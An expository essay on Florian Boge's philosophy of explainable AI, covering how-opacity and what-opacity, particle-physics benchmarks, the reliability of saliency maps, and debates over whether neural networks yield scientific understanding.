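# Florian Boge on explainable AI and scientific understanding

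## Two ways in which a neural network is opaque

Florian Boge is a philosopher of science at TU Dortmund in Germany who studies how artificial intelligence affects scientific understanding. He also has a degree in physics and, according to TU Dortmund's *Prof. Dr. Florian J. Boge*, worked from 2017 to 2023 in a research unit on the epistemology of the Large Hadron Collider, which is probably why so many of his examples come from particle physics. Throughout his work on AI, he asks whether a method that explains a model also explains the part of the world that the model makes predictions about.

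Proteins show how scientists can have a prediction without an explanation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which often determines what the protein does. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge notes that scientists have established roughly 300,000 of these shapes empirically, while AI, chiefly AlphaFold2, has predicted more than 200 million. A biologist can now look up a predicted shape without knowing why the chain folds that way.

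### Networks, explanations and opacity

Mathematically, a neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Boge illustrates this with a very small one:

y = w · max(Wx + b, 0) + c

Here x is the list of input values, W is a grid of numbers (the weights) that combines the inputs, and b is a list of offsets (the biases). The max step, called a ReLU, replaces every negative result with zero, which makes the formula nonlinear. Its output is the "hidden layer". Another list of weights, w, combines the hidden values into one number, and adding c gives the output y. A deep network repeats the hidden-layer step several times. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights and biases. It starts from random values, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands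 of times.

Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, in which all four entries of W are 1, b is (0, −1), w is (1, −2) and c is 0. Its output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is the logical function "exclusive or". But nothing in those nine numbers refers to logic. If the inputs stand for currents, the same numbers describe a circuit. According to Boge, people supply the meaning when they interpret the inputs and outputs, and the network can predict well even if the parameters in between have no meaning.

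Explainable AI (XAI) comprises methods for making AI systems or their outputs understandable to people. Many of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after training without changing it. Their best-known product is the saliency map, or heatmap, an image that marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. In one simple version, software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixel accordingly. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray learns which part of the image influenced the output, but does not necessarily learn anything about tumours. Boge later distinguished XAI that explains only the model from XAI that also looks for what in the data makes the model succeed. He does not reject these methods, and in *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) argue that researchers should make the methods'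 outputs testable.

Boge takes the notion of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person, and it concerns only relevant elements, so a mathematician who skips a trivial step in a proof has not made the proof opaque.

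In 2022 Boge argued that in deep learning two different things can be missing from a scientist's knowledge of one and the same process, the training of the network:

- How-opacity (his "h-opacity") is not knowing how a network adjusts itself to data and arrives at its function.
- What-opacity (his "w-opacity") is not knowing what a network has learned, that is, which features of the data drive its success.

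Boge thinks that deep learning shares how-opacity with complex simulations, and people often gain understanding from simulations without following every step of the computation. He takes what-opacity to be new. The writer of a simulation starts with a description of the thing to be simulated and puts it into the code, so the program contains the information about why a starting state leads to a given result. Deep learning starts with data, and the algorithm may pick out features that no one put there or has noticed.

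### What the particle physicists found

That last possibility is an empirical matter, and Boge's main evidence for it is a benchmark. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson published it, a set of 11 million simulated collisions, in *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (2014). In about half, hypothetical heavy Higgs bosons appear and decay, while in the others an ordinary process with top quarks leaves the same kinds of particles in the detector. The task is to tell the two kinds of collision apart.

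Each collision comes with 21 "low-level" features, mainly the momenta of the observed particles. Physicists usually help their classifiers along with "high-level" features that they derive from these by hand. Here there were seven, all of them invariant masses. If a particle decays into B and C, its mass follows from their energies E and momenta p:

m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

A peak in m at the right value is a sign that the particle was there. Baldi and colleagues trained a deep network (five layers, with 300 units in each hidden layer), a shallow network with one hidden layer, and boosted decision trees, a standard tool in the field. They trained each on the low-level features, on the derived features, and on both. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random signal event above a random background event, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is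 perfect.

| Classifier | Low-level only | Derived only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Once the deep network has the raw momenta, adding the masses that physicists calculate from them barely improves its performance. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the network was discovering the content of these derived features automatically, and Boge accepts their conclusion. The evidence is indirect, since equal scores show that the network used the information but not that any part of it computes a mass.

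The gap between 0.880 and 0.800 arguably matters more for Boge's purposes. The raw data contain something useful that the seven masses leave out, and the deep network used it. When Baldi and colleagues looked at which events each classifier kept, the shallow network with the seven masses tended to keep events close to the expected mass values, while the deep network with the raw data kept those and also events well away from them. They suggest that the deep network had found additional ways to cut into the region where background dominates. They do not identify those ways, which makes this a very clear case of what-opacity.

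In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) proposed a procedure for finding out what such a network has learned. They called it data planing, after the carpenter's tool. One chooses a quantity, such as the mass m, and weights each event by the inverse of how common its value of m is, for both signal and background. This makes both distributions of m flat, so the mass no longer helps to tell signal from background. One then trains a new network on the reweighted data and judges the importance of m by how far the score drops.

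The test case was a hypothetical heavy particle that decays into an electron and a positron, against a background of photons that yield the same pair. The inputs were the energies and momenta of the two decay products. In one version of the model, the new particle couples equally to left-handed and right-handed matter, and according to theory only the mass distinguishes signal from background. The deep network scored 0.989 on the original data and 0.494, no better than chance, after planing in the mass.

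In the other version, the particle couples only to left-handed matter, which also changes the directions in which the electron and positron tend to fly. A linear network, one without hidden layers, fell from 0.763 to 0.627 when the mass was planed away, so it still had other information to use. Chang and colleagues inspected the flattened distributions and noticed a difference in rapidity, a measure of motion along the beam, between the electron and the positron. Planing away both the mass and the rapidity difference brought the linear network down to 0.524 and a deep one to 0.532.

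Boge takes this to indicate that the network must have discovered the relevant quantities by itself, which is slightly stronger than the design allows. Each score after planing comes from a fresh network, so the drop directly measures how much usable information the data still hold. To infer what the original network used, Chang and colleagues assume that a deep enough network with ample training exploits all the available information. With a score of 0.989, the assumption looks safe enough, though it would not for a mediocre classifier. The physicists also had to think of mass and rapidity themselves before they could remove them, which matters for Boge's later argument that standard methods may not remove what-opacity.

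### Are the two really independent?

For a study of the "how", Boge turns to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small networks on 12 binary inputs, which makes 4,096 possible patterns, with up to seven hidden layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. The units used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. For each layer T they followed two quantities through training: the mutual information between T and the input X, and that between T and the correct label Y. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

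I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|T) is what remains of it once T is known. Plotted against each other, the two quantities trace a path for every layer.

The paths looked similar across 50 random starts. The layers first gained information about the label in a short fitting phase. At around 350 passes through the data, a far longer compression phase began, in which the layers lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same two phases with an entirely different rule for assigning labels.

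Boge counts two features of a process's opacity as independent if researchers can address them through disjoint sets of variables, each of which refers to different features of the process. He compares total opacity to a function O(h, w), in which one can fix either argument and vary the other. Chang and colleagues, for example, varied physical quantities and watched a global score without considering how the network evolved during training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby followed the state of hidden layers over time and did not need the meaning of the data, since the patterns in it could have stood for anything.

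Mutual information stays the same under any relabelling of the patterns, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby point out, so even information *about the input* does not depend on what the patterns represent. In the physics case, the separation is a little less clear than Boge suggests, because Chang and colleagues compared linear with deep networks to judge whether the remaining information was linear, and depth is a property of the architecture. Their central result, the fall in the score, does not need that comparison.

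Boge treats how-opacity and what-opacity as two dimensions of a single problem, and he does not hold that what-opacity underlies how-opacity. He grants that many XAI methods reduce both at once, though not equally. The software that produces saliency maps, for example, works through the network's parameters to mark features of the input, so reducing how-opacity can be a step towards reducing what-opacity.

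A more awkward problem is that the finding about the two phases may not hold up. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the compression phase with tanh units, then replaced them with ReLUs, the max function in Boge's example. The ReLU layers showed no compression, and their information about the input kept rising. This is partly because of how the information is measured. In a network without noise, the mutual information between input and hidden layer is generally infinite, so researchers have to sort the units' activity into bins to get a finite figure. As weights grow, tanh units pile up at their two extremes, nearly all the activity falls into two bins, and the calculated information drops. Saxe and colleagues also found no evident causal link between compression and performance on new data. However, *Visualizing Information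 Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports the two phases again, and notes that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected their critics' way of estimating the information.

Boge knew of the criticism and considered it beside the point. His criterion concerns the variables used to investigate a network, so he thinks it is enough that the study contributed to an understanding of how certain networks learn. This is a little hasty, because if the two phases were an artefact of binning, the study would be a poor example of reducing how-opacity. Work by the critics of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby can serve as the example instead. Saxe and colleagues use a model of three neurons, a random input and the size of one weight to explain why one kind of unit compresses and another does not, and the meaning of the input is again irrelevant.

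### Is what-opacity special to deep networks?

Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen doubts that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), he calls Boge's definition of how-opacity very informal and proposes two sharper notions. A network is training-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, how its parameters resulted from the training data, and inference-opaque if they cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. These notions correspond only loosely to how-opacity and what-opacity. Søgaard argues that if what-opacity were the same as inference-opacity, it could not be unique to deep networks, because people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other learning algorithms, such as kernel support vector machines. So either the uniqueness claim is false or what-opacity differs subtly from inference-opacity,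 and Søgaard leaves open what the difference might be.

Søgaard also tests where opacity comes from by adding one property to a model that everybody finds transparent and checking whether it stays transparent. Size alone can make a model opaque. A naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than combine one probability per input feature, becomes inference-opaque with a million parameters. Adding internal variables without a fixed meaning leaves a model transparent, as long as there are few of them. Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

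A natural reply for Boge is that each parameter in a giant naive Bayes classifier for film reviews still belongs to a word that anyone can read, and the classifier is hard to understand only because it has so many parameters. Boge is concerned with complex, non-obvious features that the algorithm extracted from the data, like whatever the deep network in the Higgs benchmark found beyond the seven masses. He also disagrees about size, writing that even in rather small networks it is not initially clear what individual units contribute. But the word "initially" narrows the disagreement, since a network that someone can work out with patience is opaque in Humphreys's weaker sense and not essentially opaque.

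This reply gives what-opacity its own meaning without restricting it to deep networks. In a further benchmark by Baldi and colleagues, on supersymmetric particles, the shallow network scored 0.867 on the raw features and the deep one scored 0.872. Both did slightly better with the raw features than with the derived ones alone. The shallow network therefore extracted nearly everything the deep one did in that task, and its users knew no more than the deep network's users about what had been extracted.

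Boge (2024) has since conceded, in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, that his points about what is special in deep networks may hold for any machine-learning system that combines complex learning with very general adjustable functions. His example is Theseus, a program that designs quantum optics experiments by optimising graphs. He was not answering Søgaard, whose paper appeared after the journal had accepted Boge's in November 2023. *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* instead contrasts AI with older technology. Boge says there that much of AI's opacity resembles that of measuring instruments, whose makers also know only up to a point how they work in detail. But he still regards it as new that nobody may know what the system has found in the data.

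## Why a saliency map may not show what the network found

Saliency maps look like the natural remedy for what-opacity, and Boge agrees that they can help. He doubts that they help enough where science would gain most from them, for reasons he set out in 2022:

1. Nobody assigns a meaning to a network's parameters, so the trained model does not itself explain anything.
2. To understand the world with its help, scientists must interpret the inputs and outputs, establish what the trained model represents, and connect that to a mechanism.
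3. They can do this only with concepts they already have.
4. In exploratory science, the feature behind the network's success may fit none of those concepts.

If all four are true, scientists could discover something with a network, apply the usual XAI methods, and still not understand what they had discovered.

### Models without content

Many mathematical models allow more than one interpretation. Boge's example is the damped oscillator:

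d²X/dt² + γ·dX/dt + ω²X = 0

X can be the position of a weight on a spring, in which case γ reflects friction and ω sets how fast the weight swings. X can also be the concentration of a chemical relative to some baseline, or the smoothed size of a population. Each interpretation gives every symbol a new meaning, and anyone who knows the interpretation can reason with the equation and see, for example, that more friction means faster decay. The nine numbers in the exclusive-or network, however, have no meaning under any interpretation.

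Boge calls such a model "c-instrumental", or content-free, because most of its internal elements need no meaning for it to predict well. The Rydberg formula, 1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), is an example from before deep learning. It gives the wavelengths λ of hydrogen's spectral lines for whole numbers n₁ and n₂, but it doesn't explain why the lines exist. Physicists got that explanation only from Niels Bohr's model of the atom.

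An unrealistic model can still have content. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (1971), black and white counters on a board move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even modest preferences for one's own colour produce segregated areas. The model is crude, and philosophers dispute whether it explains how any real city became segregated. But each counter stands for a resident and each move for a change of home, so the model provides at least a possible explanation that does not assume institutional racism. A network's weights lack such content and provide no comparable explanation.

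### Three steps, and the concepts they need

Boge illustrates the three steps with the search for new particles. Physicists first conceptualise the data by reading electronic signals as deposits of energy, and the deposits as tracks of particles with a certain momentum, and by labelling simulated collisions as signal or background. They then train the network. Because they know what the labels mean, they can take its output as an estimate of how much better a collision fits one hypothesis than the other. Finally, if the real data contain more signal-like collisions than the background should produce, they use their theories to infer that the particle was there.

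XAI can help with the middle step. Boge's example is AlphaFold2's predecessor, which predicted the distances between the amino acids in a protein. Its developers used integrated gradients, a method that assigns each input a share of the output, to see what the predictions depended on. For amino acids in direct contact, the most influential inputs lay within or between their secondary structures, the local coils and strands of the chain. The method reduced what-opacity, but the developers could interpret the result only because biologists already had the concept of secondary structure.

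Boge makes a similar point about SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues built to look for physical concepts in data. It had to predict the later positions of a damped pendulum from earlier ones, and all the information it used for the prediction had to pass through three units. One unit's activity came to track the damping constant, another's came to track the spring constant, and the third stayed almost inactive. Iten and colleagues could see this because they knew which two constants to plot the activity against.

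### When no concept fits

Exploratory research often begins without the right concepts. Michael Faraday took two decades to develop his idea of magnetic lines of force. The muon was so unexpected that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" Boge expects particle physics to enter another exploratory phase, because its Standard Model leaves out gravity and dark matter and experiments have ruled out many of the favoured extensions.

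Boge thinks that a gap between discovery and understanding is most likely when four conditions all hold: the research is exploratory, the network is unsupervised, it predicts something unexpected, and understanding this requires a radical conceptual shift. The lack of supervision matters because labels reflect concepts people already have. Someone who labels a collision "signal" already has a theory of what the signal is, whereas an unsupervised network gets no labels. Farina and colleagues tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, and it picked out anomalous collisions even when its training data contained a few. Such a network could flag a new kind of particle without telling physicists anything more about it.

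Boge adds that scientists may struggle under much less drastic conditions, and that even when all four conditions are present, someone may come up with the necessary idea, as happened in the quantum revolution. The Higgs benchmark supports the first claim. The network had labels and the physics was known, yet Baldi and colleagues did not identify what it had found beyond the seven masses. There is much less evidence that a network will ever force a radical shift. Such shifts have happened before, but the learned features that Boge can name, such as mass, rapidity and secondary structure, all match concepts scientists already had.

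Boge later called this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but was reacting to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers say a network has a Clever Hans problem when it succeeds by using a spurious cue, one that fails outside the training and test data. An Actually Smart Hans network succeeds by using a feature that holds across large data sets and is useful for prediction and discovery, but that people do not recognise and have no concept for.

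Heatmaps are better suited to catching a Clever Hans, although even that can take some investigation. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Their heatmaps showed that the flippers were irrelevant. Further analysis revealed that the network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. Understanding this strategy required no new concepts. Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem contingent and allows that interpretability methods "may partly help" with it, but he finds this less plausible the more new and complex concepts a network's success would require.

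### A worked example

The following example is not Boge's. Suppose that a network scores pairs of particles and that its score depends only on the invariant mass m of the pair. If the particles are so light that their own masses hardly matter, then

m² = 2·p₁·p₂·(cosh Δη − cos Δφ)

where p₁ and p₂ are their momenta across the beam, Δφ is the angle between them around the beam, and Δη measures how differently they are tilted towards it. Here are two pairs, both with Δη = 0. The last three rows show how much m changes if one input increases slightly, which is what the simplest kind of saliency map displays, up to a common factor.

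| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Momenta | 40 and 50 GeV | 80 and 100 GeV |
| Angle Δφ | 180° | 60° |
| m² | 2·40·50·2 = 8,000 GeV² | 2·80·100·0.5 = 8,000 GeV² |
| m | about 89 GeV | about 89 GeV |
| Change in m per GeV of p₁ | 1.12 GeV | 0.56 GeV |
| Change in m per GeV of p₂ | 0.89 GeV | 0.45 GeV |
| Change in m per degree of Δφ | 0 | 1.35 GeV |

The network gives both pairs the same score for the same reason, but the maps look different. The angle seems not to matter for pair A but ranks highest for pair B. The ranking also depends on the units, because it compares degrees with GeV. Both maps are accurate, but neither contains the combination that the network responds to. A physicist who knows about invariant mass might guess the combination and check it, for instance by data planing. A reader without the concept would have no reason to try it.

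A reader could still collect thousands of pairs with equal scores and fit a formula to them. That would be real progress, but the reader would be roughly where Rydberg was, with a regularity and no explanation. To explain why this combination matters, the reader would need the idea that both particles came from the decay of a third, and that the decay conserved energy and momentum.

### Do networks represent their targets after all?

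The premise about missing meaning is probably the most disputed of the four. A referee objected that single units in image networks respond to edges or colours, so a trained network might contain an internal model of the patterns in its data. Boge replied that a model is a tool used by conscious agents, and that an internal model no scientist has constructed does not literally exist. The premise therefore depends partly on how "model" is defined. Boge has also granted that the function as a whole may, in a limited sense, represent something about the system under study, as Freiesleben and colleagues hold.

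The philosopher Emily Sullivan goes further and argues that networks represent their targets in the way highly idealised toy models do. On her view, something is a representation because of how scientists interpret and use it, and it need not closely resemble its target. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), Kieval agrees that interpretation is important but replies that users of generic networks do not do the interpreting. People who work with a toy model divide it into parts, let each part stand for something, and reason from the parts to the world, whereas people who work with a generic network read off the prediction. Kieval worries that the notion of representation would become trivial if it covered anything from which people draw conclusions about a target.

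Kieval makes an exception for networks with theory built into their architecture. AlphaFold2, for instance, is designed to favor estimated distances between amino acids that obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C cannot be greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Constraints like this give scientists some reason, though not conclusive, to think that what the network learns corresponds to real structure in proteins.

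This correction to Boge's premise is sensible, but it does little to weaken his conclusion. Kieval accepts that the content of the learned representations may remain inaccessible even in these networks. Boge's argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that when training ends, nobody yet knows what the parameters stand for, if they stand for anything. Scientists would still have to take the second of Boge's steps.

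### Are the maps faithful to the model?

The maps in the worked example were accurate by construction. Real maps may be wrong about what the network used, in which case they are not "faithful" to it. Boge's worry is separate and would remain even if every map were faithful.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two early tests. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer of an image network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps stayed almost the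 same when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so looking at a map is a poor way to check it.

These tests are less decisive than they seemed. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results depend on the data, and guided backpropagation passes a modified test in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that completely uninformative maps can easily score well.

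Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved something more general about integrated gradients and SHAP, another very common method. Both are "complete", which means that the attributions Φⱼ of all the features add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over some baseline inputs X:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

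Both are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. For a model with one input, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(x) minus the baseline average. A function that rises at x and one that falls there can each have a baseline average equal to their value at x, so both get an attribution of zero. Someone who sees the zero cannot tell which way the output will move. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks. However one uses such attributions to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

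This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and took 20 test examples from each set. They tested whether the attributions showed if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method clearly beat chance. The image test is a little strict, since it concerns single pixels and people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

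To remedy this, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a group of ten pixels matters, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This works for a watermark on an X-ray, where someone already suspects those pixels.

Newer studies often use a deletion test, which removes parts of an input in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the network's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied it to seven saliency methods and a classifier for breast MRI scans, with 116 test samples. They removed patches of the scans by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the scan's lowest intensity, or masking them inside the network so that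 it could not use them. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, for three of the saliency methods and for a random removal order.

| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
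| Masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The saliency methods are hardly distinguishable from chance with black patches, but all three clearly beat it with masking, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the most principled option. In the malignant case they show, every method that explains a particular class highlights the lesion, but the methods' scores differ a good deal, so a medically plausible map is not necessarily faithful. The classifier was only 57% accurate on its three classes, and the methods might rank differently with a better one.

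Other results are just as mixed. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM did very well on 200 images, scoring 0.081 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.211 for a random order. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested eight methods for learning from networks of linked items on eight data sets, and only a few consistently yielded saliency scores that beat removing links at random. Results also depend on the measure of faithfulness. Some researchers check whether the attributions add up to the change in output, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Every complete method passes that test trivially, including the two that Bilodeau and colleagues proved can do no better than guessing. Researchers who want to rely on a map therefore have to test it on their own model, against a random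 baseline and with more than one way of removing the input.

### A defence of imperfect explanations

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts much of this evidence but argues that critics apply the wrong standard. They judge an explanation by how closely it matches the model, while scientists want to know how it relates to the phenomenon the model predicts. Science progresses through simplifications that are strictly false, and an approximate explanation can likewise suggest a hypothesis to test by other means. Oh adds that scientists must validate the method for their task and be open about its limits.

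This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect faithfulness. But faithfulness still matters, because a misleading map may inspire a true hypothesis about tumours without being evidence that the network had found it. The defence is also weaker against Boge's own problem, since people can only state a hypothesis in concepts they have. Still, a description that explains nothing can help people to form new concepts. Boge himself mentions that Bohr credited the Rydberg formula with a major influence on his model of the atom, which came about 25 years later and relied on concepts unknown to Rydberg.

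## What an explanation must do to yield scientific understanding

Boge assumes that scientists need some explanation of a network before it can help them understand much. Sullivan (2022) disagrees, arguing in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity matters much less than *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan starts with Schelling's model of segregation. It works equally well as computer code or with coins on a chessboard, and people can learn from it without following every coin. According to Sullivan, the model lacked evidence in 1971 that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move. Limited evidence appeared two decades later.

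She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One detects melanoma in photographs of moles. Dermatologists already know a lot about how skin cancer looks, so the link is strong, and doctors can use the network to understand why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test reveals little. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
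- A third network guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and was right about men 91% of the time when it had five pictures of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence about the world matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. The objection about grooming depends on knowing what the third network responded to. Boge and Mosig similarly reply that what-opacity can itself break the link between model and phenomenon. Sullivan concedes that a model would provide little understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs, and she recommends saliency maps to check that a classifier does not recognise wolves by the snow behind them. If she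 means that understanding comes from machine learning combined with XAI, Boge and Mosig largely agree with her.

### Knowing the shapes without knowing why

AlphaFold2 is a harder case for Sullivan because its link to the evidence is excellent. It learned from about 170,000 known protein structures and predicts new ones very well. But as the science writer Philip Ball remarked, it evades the protein-folding problem more than it solves it.

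In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Räz and Beisbart reply to Sullivan, whom they think right about objectual understanding but wrong about explanatory understanding. Objectual understanding is a grasp of a subject as a whole and of how its parts are connected. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case. A biologist who studies AlphaFold2's predictions may come to know proteins much better, and so gain objectual understanding, without learning why any of them fold as they do.

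In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge accepts this and considers the understanding that comes directly from predictions significantly weaker. That ranking is open to dispute because, as he notes, the philosopher Catherine Elgin regards objectual understanding as the more basic and usually more comprehensive kind.

The most precise reply to Sullivan is in Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025). To understand why something happened, he argues, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it with good reason, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened if conditions had been slightly different. He then writes out what a network's prediction amounts to as an argument:

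1. The inputs are true of the system under study.
2. The system behaves as the network's function f describes.
3. Therefore the outputs are true of the system.

No law, cause or mechanism is visible in this argument. The second premise might break down into laws of nature if someone analysed the network, but the network's users typically don't know whether it does. Users of a conventional weather simulation do know that it relies on physical laws, because programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it. Strong evidence for the link gives scientists a reason to believe the second premise but does not make it an explanation.

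Beisbart also discusses an apparent counterexample. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits and then searched for a short formula that reproduced what it had learned. They found Newton's law of gravitation. However, they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

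He broadly agrees with Boge's 2022 account but finds it incomplete. He argues that a network must use a variable that belongs in the explanation to make its prediction, not just contain it. He also thinks Boge says too little about the scientist, who must be able to work with the explanation and have reasons to accept it.

Beisbart's paper is more hopeful about what scientists can learn by running a trained model many times and changing one input to see what difference it makes. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a climate model that consisted of decision trees. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the inputs included the human influence on the Earth's energy balance. This result points to a cause, provided that no other cause changes along with the input, and researchers usually need to know a good deal about the climate already to rule out such a change.

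### From a heatmap to a hypothesis

Räz and Beisbart concluded that scientists need to understand how a network behaves in general. Boge and Mosig think this requirement is too strong, because scientists can learn which features a network uses without learning how it uses them. For example, when Chang and colleagues removed the mass from their collision data, they learned what information the network needed but nothing about its inner workings.

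Boge and Mosig therefore distinguish XAI in the narrow sense, which explains only the model, from XAI in the broad sense, which also looks for the features of the data, and so perhaps of the world, that make the model succeed. Data planing is XAI only in the broad sense. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's study of information in hidden layers concerns how networks learn rather than what they find, so it is XAI only in the narrow sense. Many methods serve both purposes. LIME fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single input and lists the features that mattered most. An engineer can use the list to check the network, and a biologist who trusts the network can use it to look for a mechanism in cells.

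This distinction helps with a problem about explaining things with large networks. Philosophers of science commonly hold that people can explain something with a theory only if they understand the theory, and nobody understands a large network in that way. Boge and Mosig answer that scientists need to understand only the representation that the XAI method produces, such as a heatmap or a list of features. They call a representation interpretable to the extent that scientists can easily draw conclusions from it about what it represents. Combined with knowledge of the field, the representation may suggest a hypothesis about the world that may then explain something.

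AlphaFold2, for example, gives a confidence score for each part of a protein structure it predicts. Guo and colleagues treated these scores as a measure of how rigid or flexible each part is, and compared them with simulations of moving proteins. They found that AlphaFold2's output contains information about movement as well as shape. But the explanation of the movement came from the simulations, and without them the scores would have indicated only confidence in the predicted structure.

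### Why the hypothesis needs a test

A person with a heatmap and some knowledge of the field can nearly always think of a plausible story. Boge and Mosig compare this with the "just-so stories" that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology in 1979. Some biologists assumed that every trait had evolved because it was useful. Whenever one account failed, they could invent another, so no evidence could count against the assumption. Biologists have successfully tested particular explanations by natural selection, so Boge and Mosig do not conclude that such explanations are unscientific. They want researchers likewise to test each explanation from XAI.

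The history of scurvy shows what can go wrong without an explanation. James Lind's eighteenth-century trial showed that lemons cured the disease, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had ruined it, and West Indian limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and made a cheap synthetic remedy possible.

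To make explanations from XAI testable, Boge and Mosig adopt a framework that Schuhmacher and colleagues published in 2022 under the name "falsifiable XAI". It works as follows:

1. Researchers take a sample, such as a thin slice of tissue, and label it so that they can find it again.
2. A first experiment, such as imaging under a microscope, turns the sample into data.
3. A network classifies the data, and an XAI method adds a representation, such as a heatmap.
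4. The researchers use their knowledge of the field to state a hypothesis that connects the heatmap to the sample, for instance that the highlighted areas contain tumour.
5. They work out what other experiments on that sample, or on similar ones, should show if the hypothesis is true.
6. They carry out these experiments and become more or less confident in the hypothesis. If it holds up well, they can use it to train a better network.

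The fourth step is crucial. With a hypothesis about the tissue, researchers can cut out the highlighted areas and look for cancer mutations there. If the hypothesis were about the image, they could only re-examine the image, which contains no direct evidence of mutations or active genes.

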